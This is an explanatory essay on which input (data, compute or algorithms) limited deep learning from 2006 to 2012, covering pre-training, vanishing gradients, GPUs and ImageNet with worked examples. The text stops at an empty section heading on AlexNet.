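# Which input limited deep learning at each stage, 2006 to 2025

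## What are the inputs to deep learning, and when does one of them bind?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It underlies image recognition, speech recognition, machine translation and the language models behind chatbots. Its central ideas date from the 1980s or earlier, but most of its practical success came after 2006, and people still disagree about why it came then. A deep learning system needs data, computing power, algorithms and people to combine them, and a shortage of any one can waste the others. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes it as well known that algorithms, data and computing power drive progress, but their relative importance as much less obvious.

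### How a neural network learns

Deep learning uses neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most popular such function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. Training means finding good values for the weights, and a typical system in 2015 could have hundreds of millions of them (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015).

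Suppose the task is to sort photographs into houses, cars, people and pets. The programmer collects photographs labelled by category, runs a few of them through the network and gets a score for each category. A formula turns the gap between those scores and the right answers into one number, the error. The program then computes the gradient, which shows how much the error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with the next few photographs. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. It is "stochastic" because a few photographs give only a noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole collection. Afterwards the programmer measures the error on photographs not used in training, because a network that had only memorised its examples would be useless on new ones.

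Finding the gradient is hard for weights deep inside the network because the right answer is given only for the final output, not for the units in the middle. Backpropagation solves this with the chain rule, working from the output back towards the input. The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) and one output. The input is 1, the weight into the hidden unit is 2 and the weight out of it is 3, so the hidden unit gives 2 and the output is 6. The right answer is 5. If the error is half the squared gap between the two, it is 0.5, and its slope with respect to the output is 6 − 5 = 1. The slope for the outer weight is 1 times the hidden unit's value, or 2. The slope for the inner weight is 1 times the outer weight times the input, or 3. Lowering each weight by a twentieth of its slope, to 2.9 for the outer and 1.85 for the inner, reduces the output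 to about 5.37 and the error to about 0.07.

In a large network, the same calculation gives every slope in one backward pass, whereas nudging each weight separately would take millions of runs for a single step. Several groups found the method independently in the 1970s and 1980s. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) emphasized that the hidden units come to represent useful features of the task, which set the method apart from earlier, simpler ones. In an image network, the first layer typically learns to respond to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects, without an engineer designing any of these features.

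### What each input contributes

Data determine what a network can learn. A large network trained on too few examples fits their random details and fails on new cases, which is called overfitting. Labelled data include the right answer, such as the label "dog" on a photograph, which someone has to attach. Unlabelled data, such as raw text or recordings, are far more plentiful, and they can also train a network if the task is to reconstruct the input or predict a missing piece of it. Researchers often pre-train a network this way and then adapt it to a task with a smaller labelled set, so unlabelled data can partly substitute for labelled data. According to LeCun and colleagues, pre-training helped most when labels were very scarce and turned out to be unnecessary with larger labelled sets.

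Compute is the arithmetic needed to train or run a network, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Processing each example takes arithmetic roughly in proportion to the network's connections, so the total grows with the size of the network times the number of examples. More data therefore help only if there is enough compute to process them. Epoch AI estimates training compute either by counting the operations directly or by multiplying the training time by the speed of the chips. The second method involves guesswork because developers often leave out the details, and Epoch AI often assumed that the chips ran at 10% of their capacity. Both methods cover only the final training run, because few developers report their experiments. This may leave out a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and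 colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took only 10% of the compute that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent on research and development in 2024.

Algorithms here means both a network's architecture, which is how its layers and connections are arranged, and the methods for training it. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn the same pattern separately for each position, and it generalises better as a result. Because a better algorithm gets the same result from less arithmetic, Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

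Researchers contribute to a training run indirectly, by choosing the architecture, assembling the data, writing the software and deciding which experiments to run. A shortage of good researchers can therefore look from outside like a shortage of good algorithms or good data. Software also acts indirectly. The graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel, let speech researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster from about 2009, and LeCun and colleagues credit both the chips' speed and how convenient they had become to program.

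### What it means for an input to bind

The binding input is the one that, with the others held fixed, would have improved results most for its cost if researchers had had more of it. Asking which input was necessary can't identify the binding one, because deep learning needs all of them.

The idea of a binding constraint comes from development economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advised governments to look for the constraint whose relaxation would yield the largest direct benefit, instead of working through long lists of reforms, and warned against confusing that constraint with the most conspicuous defect. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for a country's growth if its firms have little wish to invest. Similarly, a laboratory with a tiny collection of photographs may gain little from adding more if its network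 is too small to use them. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) adds that no one can diagnose an input in isolation, because it binds only when it is scarcer than the inputs that complement it.

How much scarcity matters depends on whether the inputs can replace each other. Let Y be some measure of results, D the amount of data and C the amount of compute. A strict bottleneck has the form

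Y = min(D, C),

so that results equal whichever input is smaller. Partial substitution can have the form

Y = √(D·C).

Now let D = 1 and C = 4. Under the strict bottleneck, Y is 1. Doubling the data raises it to 2, while doubling the compute leaves it at 1. Under the square root, Y is 2, and doubling either input raises it by 41%, to about 2.83.

An input can still bind in the square-root case. Doubling the data takes one more unit, while doubling the compute takes four more, and one more unit of compute would raise Y by only 12%. If a unit of each costs the same, data are the binding input by a wide margin. If a unit of data costs four times as much, money spent on either input is equally effective. Any claim that an input binds therefore includes a claim about prices, which historical accounts often leave out.

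Both formulas are special cases of one that economists call the constant-elasticity form:

Y = (a·D^r + (1 − a)·C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of data against compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to data, a developer who minimises costs will use about σ% more compute per unit of data. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the strict bottleneck. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, D^a·C^(1−a), which is the square root of D·C when a = ½. When σ is above 1, the inputs replace each other easily. With a = ½ and the same starting point of D = 1 and C = 4, the gains are as follows.

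| σ | Y at the start | Gain from doubling data | Gain from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 67% | 11% |
| 1 | 2 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30% | 63% |

The value of σ therefore matters a great deal, but it is very hard to measure. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it for a different pair of inputs, research compute and researchers. Using 27 yearly observations of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, they measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute and researchers substitute easily for each other. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the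 estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for a strict bottleneck.

The same data thus support nearly opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need computation in general or large experiments in particular. The data are also thin. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year, and they acknowledge that a large change in this ratio over time could make both estimates wrong.

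### Missing, unaffordable or badly used

People say that a field "lacked" an input in at least three situations. The input may not exist, such as when no chip of the required speed is on sale at any price or no one has thought of the algorithm. It may exist but cost more than the researchers can pay. Or it may be available and affordable, but nobody uses it well. Santos and Hani make a similar distinction for skilled labour, where a country may lack the skills, workers with the skills may be in the wrong jobs, or firms may find those workers too costly or risky to hire.

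Because of cost, the binding input can differ between organisations. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with pre-training runs that occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute on that scale can bind for a university but not for a large company in the same year. With data, too, it can be hard to separate what is missing from what is unaffordable. Before anyone built ImageNet, the labelled photograph collection that became the field's main testing ground, a rich sponsor could have paid people to label photographs. But the finished collection did not exist, and perhaps no one believed it was worth paying for.

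Poor use is the easiest case to overlook, because the poorly used input still appears on a list of what was available. By the late 1990s backpropagation was public knowledge and convolutional networks already worked in practice. LeCun and colleagues recall that most machine-learning researchers nevertheless abandoned neural networks, partly because they expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve. These minima turned out to be rarely a problem in large networks. When researchers neglect a sound method because of a mistaken belief, the input in short supply is people willing to try it.

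### Evidence and degrees of confidence

Economists identify a binding input partly by its price, since buyers will pay a premium for whatever is scarcest. That test works tolerably for chips and staff, but not for ideas, which anyone can copy once they are published, or for text that developers collect from the web without paying. Santos and Hani also list a sign that applies better to deep learning, which is that people try to work around a binding constraint. Researchers do this when they pre-train on unlabelled data because they have few labels. Besides these hints, four kinds of evidence are relevant to the history of deep learning.

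Sometimes one input arrives without the others. If faster chips arrive and results hardly improve until a new data set appears, compute alone was not enough. Similarly, backpropagation was available after 1986, but general success did not follow. Such cases show that the input that arrived was insufficient, but not which missing input mattered most. They are also rare, because several inputs usually change together.

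In a controlled re-run, an engineer rebuilds an old system, changes only the number of training examples or only the training method, and measures the difference. An ablation is a similar experiment that removes or replaces one component of a system to see how much it contributed. These are the cleanest comparisons available, but they are biased because the engineer already knows which changes work. They can show that more data would have helped a 1989 network, but not how hard it would have been to collect that data in 1989 or to find a better method without hindsight.

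Statistical attribution fits a formula to data from many systems or years and divides the progress among the inputs. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a Cobb–Douglas formula to five decades of AI research output, with an exponent of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour. Doubling compute therefore raises output by 15%, and doubling labour raises it by 74%. Yet the paper also presents its model as support for the view that Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, has been the primary driver of progress. Both can be true, because an input that grew fast can account for most of the past growth even if the same percentage increase in another input would have raised output more. For example, Epoch AI found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before the deep learning era, or 64-fold in ten years. With an exponent of 0.2, that multiplies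 output by 2.3, while doubling the number of researchers over the same decade would multiply it by 1.7. A Cobb–Douglas formula also assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, so it could not reveal a strict bottleneck.

The people who did the work can testify to things that no data set records, such as which experiments they gave up for lack of machines. But they remember selectively and tend to favor the input they supplied. They can also be sincere, largely agree with one another and still be wrong about the obstacle, as experts were when they feared local minima.

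We can then hold a claim about a binding input with strong, moderate or weak confidence. Strong confidence requires at least two kinds of evidence that agree, one of them a comparison in which little changed besides the input in question, and no serious rival explanation. Confidence is moderate when a claim has one such comparison behind it, or several less direct pieces of evidence that agree, but a rival explanation remains open. Confidence is weak when a claim rests on testimony alone, on two trends that rose together, or on an estimate that a reasonable change of assumptions would overturn. By that standard, any value of σ from Whitfill and Wu's data is weak evidence.

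## What held neural networks back from 2006 to 2011?

In 2006 most machine-learning researchers believed that backpropagation alone could not train a deep network (one with roughly three or more hidden layers) well. In their experience, networks with many layers generally did no better than networks with one or two, and often did worse. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues add in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that researchers seldom reported such failures because they were negative results. The main exception was the convolutional network, which has few weights to learn because it reuses them across the image. Much of the field had moved to support vector machines, which in effect have only two levels of computation.

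If existing methods could not train deep networks, deep learning lacked an algorithm. But after a week on a slow computer, a network that learns very slowly looks much like one that will never learn, so the shortage may have been of compute instead. The labelled datasets of the time may also have been too small for a large network to show any advantage.

### Why gradients vanish

The pessimists also had a theoretical argument, the vanishing gradient, which Sepp Hochreiter had analysed in 1991. In the worked example of backpropagation above, the slope for the inner weight was the output's slope times the outer weight times the input. In a deeper network, each layer between a weight and the output multiplies this product by another weight and by the slope of that layer's non-linear function.

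Most networks of the time used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes a unit's summed input into the range from 0 to 1, or the similar tanh function, which runs from −1 to 1. The sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼. In a chain of single units with weights of 1, each layer therefore divides the gradient by at least 4, and five layers divide it by at least 1,024. Far from zero, the sigmoid is almost flat, and a unit there is called saturated. At an input of 5 the slope is below 0.007, so three saturated units in a row can divide the gradient by more than a million. The layers nearest the input then hardly change during training, although every later layer depends on what they detect.

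### Training one layer at a time

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) introduced a way to train the early layers without sending a gradient down through the later ones. The method's building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of visible units that hold the data and a layer of hidden units. Connections run between the two layers but not within either. Each unit turns on with a probability that rises with the weighted sum of its inputs.

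To train one of these machines, the program places an image on the visible units and lets them switch the hidden units on or off. It then runs the connections in reverse to reconstruct the image from the hidden units, and computes the hidden units once more from the reconstruction. The weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j changes by

Δw = η(⟨v_i h_j⟩ for the real image − ⟨v_i h_j⟩ for the reconstruction),

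where η is a small step size and the angle brackets are an average of how often both units are on together. The rule strengthens patterns that occur in real images and weakens those that the machine invents. It needs no labels, and no error signal from above.

A deep network is then a stack of such machines:

1. Train the first machine on the images.
2. Freeze its weights, pass every image through it and record the states of the hidden units.
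3. Train a second machine with those recorded states as its data, and repeat for as many layers as the network needs.
4. Adjust all the layers together, which researchers call fine-tuning.

Hinton and colleagues fine-tuned the stack as a model that could generate images along with their labels. Bengio and colleagues described the more familiar option of adding an output layer and running ordinary backpropagation on labelled examples. The gradient still has to pass through every layer, but training starts from weights that already detect something useful.

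The test used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. A stack with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights misclassified 1.25% of the test digits, compared with 1.4% for support vector machines and 1.5% for the best backpropagation networks not specially tailored to the task. The lead over support vector machines was only 15 digits in 10,000, too small to persuade many people that deep networks were more accurate. The result mattered more because it showed that a deep network of this size could learn at all.

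Bengio and colleagues then looked for the reason. In one experiment, a network had to classify the next month's return on cotton futures from 13 averages of past returns. Without pre-training, it misclassified 45.2% of its training examples and 43.0% of new ones. Pre-training reduced these errors to 35.7% and 35.8%, and a variant that also used the labels during pre-training reduced them to 27.5% and 31.4%. Because the network without pre-training did badly even on its training examples, the problem was gradient descent failing to find good weights, not overfitting. The evidence is narrow, however. On a second task, about abalone, pre-training made almost no difference, and on the cotton task the gain disappeared when the first layer was designed for on/off inputs.

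### Better starting weights and simpler units

Pre-training is, among other things, an elaborate way to choose starting weights. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked what was wrong with the ordinary ones. The usual rule, for a layer that receives input from n units, was to pick each weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n. A weight chosen this way has a variance of 1/(3n). The gradient at a unit is a sum over the units of the next layer, each multiplied by a weight. If all layers have n units and the non-linear function has a slope of 1 near zero, as tanh does, the variance of the gradient changes at each layer by a factor of

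n × 1/(3n) = 1/3.

After five layers the variance has fallen to 1/243 of its original value, and the typical gradient to about a sixteenth. Choosing weights whose variance times n equals 1 prevents this. When neighbouring layers differ in width, no single variance keeps both the forward signal and the backward gradient steady. Glorot and Bengio compromised on a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), which means choosing weights between −√6/√(n_in + n_out) and +√6/√(n_in + n_out). For layers of equal width, this is the old range multiplied by √3 (about 1.73).

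"Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks" (2010) tested a new way of setting starting weights on computer-generated pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. The new weights cut a tanh network's error from 27.15% to 15.60%. They helped less on real images, cutting error from 1.76% to 1.64% on MNIST and from 55.9% to 52.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. A sigmoid network with the old starting weights got 82.6% of the shapes wrong, compared with about 89% for random guessing among the nine possible answers. Its top hidden layer saturated almost at once. Such a network slowly recovered if it had four hidden layers, but never with five. The program could generate unlimited shapes, so more data could not have fixed this network.

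The vanishing gradient was only part of the explanation. The slope for a weight is the signal from below times the gradient from above. Under the old rule for starting weights, the signal shrinks going up just as the gradient shrinks going down, so the slopes are about equal in all layers at the start of training. The shrinking of the gradient also reversed soon after training began. Glorot and Bengio admit that many of their observations remained unexplained and that good starting weights removed only "a good part" of the gap with pre-trained networks.

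The following year Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, replaced the sigmoid and tanh with the rectified linear unit described earlier, max(0, x). Its slope is 1 whenever x is positive, so it doesn't shrink the gradient along a path of active units. Units at zero did no visible harm as long as others in each layer stayed active, though researchers had worried that they would block the gradient. The table gives the paper's test errors for matched networks with and without pre-training.

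| Data set | Training images | Rectified, pre-trained | Rectified, not pre-trained | Tanh, pre-trained | Tanh, not pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 1.20% | 1.43% | 1.16% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 49.96% | 50.86% | 50.79% | 52.62% |
| NORB toys | 233,172 | 16.46% | 16.40% | 17.66% | 19.29% |
| Distorted characters | 81.9 million | 32.86% | 32.64% | 35.89% | 36.46% |

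Pre-training didn't help networks with rectified units on the two larger data sets, but it still helped a little on the two smaller ones. Four data sets that differ in many other ways can't establish a rule about size, but the pattern fits the view that pre-training both made optimisation easier and made better use of scarce labels, and that rectified units replaced only the first benefit. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton say much the same in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021). They call the success of rectified units a surprise, and credit pre-training with overcoming the common belief that deep networks were hard to train.

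The inventors of pre-training agree with the results of the controlled comparisons, so we can be highly confident that optimisation did not require pre-training once large labelled datasets were available. Algorithms may still have held the field back, because sigmoid networks with badly scaled weights did fail and needed a better training method. That method was far simpler than researchers had expected in 2006, and it added no computation.

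### What graphics processors changed

Pre-training used a lot of compute. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) listed recent pre-trained networks, which had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights each. They wanted to train networks with 100 million weights, which would have taken several weeks on an ordinary processor but took about a day on a GPU.

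To train quickly on a GPU, researchers also had to limit the time spent moving data. On Raina and colleagues' machine, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of that time. Moving the numbers in and out of the GPU's memory took the rest. The team therefore kept all the weights on the GPU throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches. Programming was another obstacle. For a few years, researchers could buy GPUs but had no convenient way to use them, because they had to write every calculation as a graphics operation. That changed in 2007, when the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for these chips.

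The speed-up depended on the network. Compared with a dual-core processor running well-optimised software, the GPU was 12.9 times faster for the smallest restricted Boltzmann machine and 72.6 times faster for the largest. The largest had 45 million weights, and the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the processor took almost 35 hours. Raina and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives the speed-up as up to 70 times. Another version in an online index gives 55, but the proceedings version takes precedence. Neither figure applies to the 100-million-weight network. That network gave each patch of the image its own hidden units, so the GPU had to work on many small matrices instead of a few large ones, and in timings of this design it was only about 10 times faster.

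Raina and colleagues measured only running time, not recognition errors. Their results are good evidence that compute limited the size of networks, but they do not show whether small size limited performance.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether deep networks really didn't work with backpropagation or just needed more training time, and why nobody had published an attempt with very large networks. Their networks had no convolutions and no pre-training. Before each pass through MNIST, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training digits, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice.

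| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1500, 1000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| nine layers of 1000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

Cireşan and colleagues trained their networks on a GPU, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Their best network would have taken roughly six months to train on the ordinary processor. They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

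Their result supports this less firmly than it may seem. The previous best error was 0.39%, from a convolutional network with pre-training. The new record got only four more digits right in 10,000, which could be luck. It is more impressive that such a simple method matched the complicated ones. The method was also less simple than its description suggests. Cireşan and colleagues chose all their starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05. For a layer of 1,000 units, the usual rule gives a range of ±0.032 and Glorot and Bengio's rule gives ±0.055. Their range was therefore close to Glorot and Bengio's, or above it in the wider layers, whether or not they intended this. They also used a scaled tanh instead of the sigmoid. With worse choices, the same 114 hours of training might not have worked.

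Compute also substituted for hand-labelled data. The warped digits gave the network an almost unlimited supply of labelled examples, but only a fast machine could work through them. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) also used GPUs, training convolutional networks 10 to 60 times faster than on an ordinary processor. For their largest networks, one pass through the data took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. They reached errors of 0.35% on MNIST, 2.53% on NORB (stereo photographs of toys) and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, the last two of which were records.

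On CIFAR-10, a network with 100 feature maps per layer (each a bank of units that detects one feature across the whole image) had an error of 28.87% when trained on the original photographs. Randomly shifting each photograph by up to 5% during training cut the error to 20.26%. Increasing the number of maps to 300 then lowered it only to 19.51%, though each pass took almost five times as long, and 400 maps brought no further gain. Artificial data therefore helped far more than a larger network did. However, the engineer must know which changes leave the right answer intact. Warping and rotation helped with digits but seemed to hurt with the toys, which are three-dimensional.

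Cireşan and colleagues called their networks the best available image recognisers "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size". A 2011 contest to recognise traffic signs had such a dataset. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports that a group of their networks won the contest and did better than people, who got 1.19% wrong. Schmidhuber was a member of the team, so he is not neutral about the result's importance, but the contest's organisers made the comparison with people.

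### Speech had the labels already

Speech recognition had large labelled collections well before image recognition did, so it gives some idea of what happened when data were not scarce. The task was acoustic modelling, or estimating which fragment of a speech sound the speaker is making in a brief slice of audio. In 2009 two graduate students used Nvidia GPUs to train deep networks with pre-training, and slightly beat the best existing systems on TIMIT, a standard test collection. In 2010 essentially the same network beat existing systems on large-vocabulary speech, and by 2012 Google was using a version for voice search on Android phones. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall that earlier work on specialised chips had shown neural networks could compete in speech recognition given enough processing power.

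Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised the work in Toronto, told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that the early success in speech came from the data. Speech researchers had millions of examples thanks to a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which wanted to be able to compare systems. Hinton added that speech is also easier than vision. This is a serious rival explanation for why speech came first, so comparing the two fields gives only weak evidence that vision was short of labels. The speech results are better evidence about compute, because the labelled recordings already existed and neural networks took the lead once GPUs and pre-training arrived. However, GPUs and pre-training arrived together, and the speech results can't separate their effects.

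Hinton also recalls telling about a thousand researchers at a conference in 2009 to buy Nvidia GPUs, which made programs about 30 times faster. A former student had passed on the same advice in about 2006. If these dates are right, some of the delay came from the news spreading slowly, not from a lack of chips.

### A 1989 network with modern help

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to measure the inputs directly by rebuilding a convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The original network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits. The original images are lost, so Karpathy used shrunken digits from MNIST instead. His laptop repeated the training in about 90 seconds, and the rebuilt network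 made 82 errors.

Karpathy then added methods that researchers had developed since, one after another:

- A modern error formula for classification left the test result slightly worse, at 87 errors, although the network now fitted its training examples perfectly.
- A newer version of gradient descent reduced the errors to 72.
- Shifting the images by up to one pixel, with 60 passes through the data instead of 23, reduced them to 43.
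- Rectified units and dropout, which switches off some units at random during training to prevent overfitting, reduced them to 32 after 80 passes.

In a separate run, Karpathy kept the 1989 methods but used 50,000 training images, about seven times as many, which left 54 errors. Combining modern methods with the larger training set left 24.

On these figures, methods helped more than data, but the comparison overstates their advantage. The biggest single improvement, from 72 errors to 43, came from shifting the images, which is a way to create more data. Both the modern methods and the larger dataset also used extra compute. Training with the modern methods took almost four times as long, or nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. The run with more data made 100 passes through 50,000 images. It processed about 30 times as many images as the original run, counting repeats, which would have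 taken about three months on the old workstation. LeCun's group could therefore have made little use of seven times the data.

Karpathy found that using more compute only for extra passes through the original data, with the original methods, did not improve the results much. Training a larger network is a more important use of compute, but Karpathy deliberately kept the size fixed and so did not test it. Results from a network with fewer than 10,000 weights don't establish how one with millions would perform on the same data, or how much techniques that matter mainly in very large networks would help. Karpathy expected that further gains would need a larger model and hence a bigger computer. The digit networks of Cireşan and colleagues are better evidence on that point, since the largest had over 1,200 times as many weights.

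### Hinton's diagnosis

In his interview with Mitchell, Hinton says that backpropagation had been essentially the right method since the 1980s. "We needed more data and more compute", he says, adding that the field did not realise this was the main problem. In one of his 1986 demonstrations, a network learned family relationships from 104 training examples. Hinton counts better units and better ways to prevent overfitting among the "other little problems", and says that later inventions such as the Transformer were needed for efficiency.

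Hinton's diagnosis is easy to make in hindsight, and he helped to popularise backpropagation. But he also led the work on layer-by-layer pre-training, which his diagnosis makes look less important, so he wasn't simply favouring the input he supplied. The field did overlook the possibility. Cireşan and colleagues could find no published attempt to train a very large plain network on MNIST, a test researchers had used for more than a decade.

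The GPU timings, the digit results and the speech results support moderate confidence that compute was the limiting input for large networks by about 2009. Confidence can't be higher because better starting weights and better units arrived in the same years, and no one ran the experiment that would have settled the question, which was to train a large sigmoid network from the old starting weights for 40 times as long. The five-layer sigmoid network that never recovered suggests that extra training time would sometimes not have helped.

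There is less evidence about labelled data. MNIST was nearly solved by 2011, and CIFAR-10 had only 5,000 training images per category, so researchers couldn't use either to test how a large network would perform with a large collection of ordinary photographs. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was the first prominent test of this.

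## Was labelled data or GPU computing the missing input in 2012?

In autumn 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, won a contest to recognise objects in photographs by such a wide margin that most of computer vision switched to deep learning within a year or two. AlexNet had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs on two GPUs. In 2006 researchers had neither a labelled collection of that size nor a convenient way to program a GPU, so the lack of either could have held the field back. Between 2009 and 2013 several groups had plenty of one and little of the other, and their results help to separate the two explanations.

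### Building ImageNet

AlexNet's photographs came from ImageNet, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007. Li's previous collection, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images in 101 categories, and she had checked them herself over a few months. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on Li's memoir, traces the new project to an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of objects. Li wanted a collection on that scale. She took the categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 English words, removing verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns until about 22,000 kinds of things remained.

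Search engines could supply candidate photographs for any category, but many showed something else, so a person had to check each one. Li planned to hire Princeton undergraduates, until she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the work would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut this to two years. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted through 160 million candidates to produce a collection of 14 million images, and Li's laboratory paid three people to look at each image in the collection. A typical worker could check 50 images a minute. At that speed, one person would need about 53,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work, to look at every candidate once.

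A university laboratory could not have built a labelled image collection the size of ImageNet before Mechanical Turk opened, a couple of years before Li started. Even afterwards, a laboratory could barely afford one, and few people wanted it. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea much too far, and colleagues doubted that existing algorithms could benefit from so many images. When Li's team presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, it was given a poster instead of a talk.

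### Labels without deep networks

Li turned ImageNet into an annual contest to attract attention. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions had taken part by 2014. Contestants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

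The winners in 2010 and 2011 both used support vector machines, which separate two groups of examples by the widest possible gap. An engineer first turns each photograph into a list of numbers, x, with a fixed recipe, such as counting the edges that run in each direction in each part of the picture. The program then looks for weights w and an offset b that make w·x + b positive for dogs, say, and negative for everything else. It does this by minimising

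½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where yᵢ is +1 if photograph i shows a dog and −1 if it doesn't. The first term widens the gap. The second adds a penalty for each example that falls inside the gap or on the wrong side of it, and C sets the balance between the two. For 1,000 categories, the program trains one separator per category and ranks the scores. Training changes only w and b, never the recipe. If the recipe throws away the detail that distinguishes two breeds of terrier, more photographs of terriers can't bring it back.

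The 2010 winner of the ImageNet contest had a top-5 error of 28.2% after four days of training on three eight-core computers. The 2011 winner reached about 25.8%. Li called the first result only a slight improvement on existing work, and after the second she began to wonder whether the critics had been right. In 2012, the best entry using the older methods still had an error of 26.2%. Over three contests with ImageNet's labels, the error of the older methods had therefore fallen by only about two percentage points, though the contests used slightly different versions of the data.

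A controlled experiment from the same period supports the same conclusion. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) collected about ten times as many training images for 11 categories from PASCAL, an older and much smaller contest, raising the total from 4,609 to 50,772. Labelling had become quick by then, and workers on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around the objects in 10,000 images in under an hour.

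The detectors they tested slide a window across the image and compare its pattern of edges with a set of templates, each trained as a support vector machine. Adding data to a single template sometimes made it worse, until the researchers chose C afresh for each amount of data, which many ready-made detectors did not do. After this correction more data helped, but the gains became small at about 100 examples per template and ten templates. Performance still rose slowly with the logarithm of the number of examples. For the category that improved fastest, motorbikes, extending the line to an average precision of 95% would take about a trillion examples. (Average precision rewards a detector for finding the objects without raising false alarms.)

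Better models improved accuracy far more than additional data did. On faces, the templates reached 76% with 900 training examples. A model made of movable parts reached 91% with fewer than 200, although it also needed people to mark facial landmarks on each example. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the templates would have needed ten billion faces to match it, and they conjecture that the largest gains will come from better representations and learning algorithms. They presented a first version, *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?* (2012), in the month that AlexNet entered the ImageNet contest. But the conjecture as given here comes from the 2015 version, so it may partly reflect hindsight.

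With the contests and the experiment in agreement, confidence can be strong that labelled data alone were not enough.

### AlexNet and its competitors

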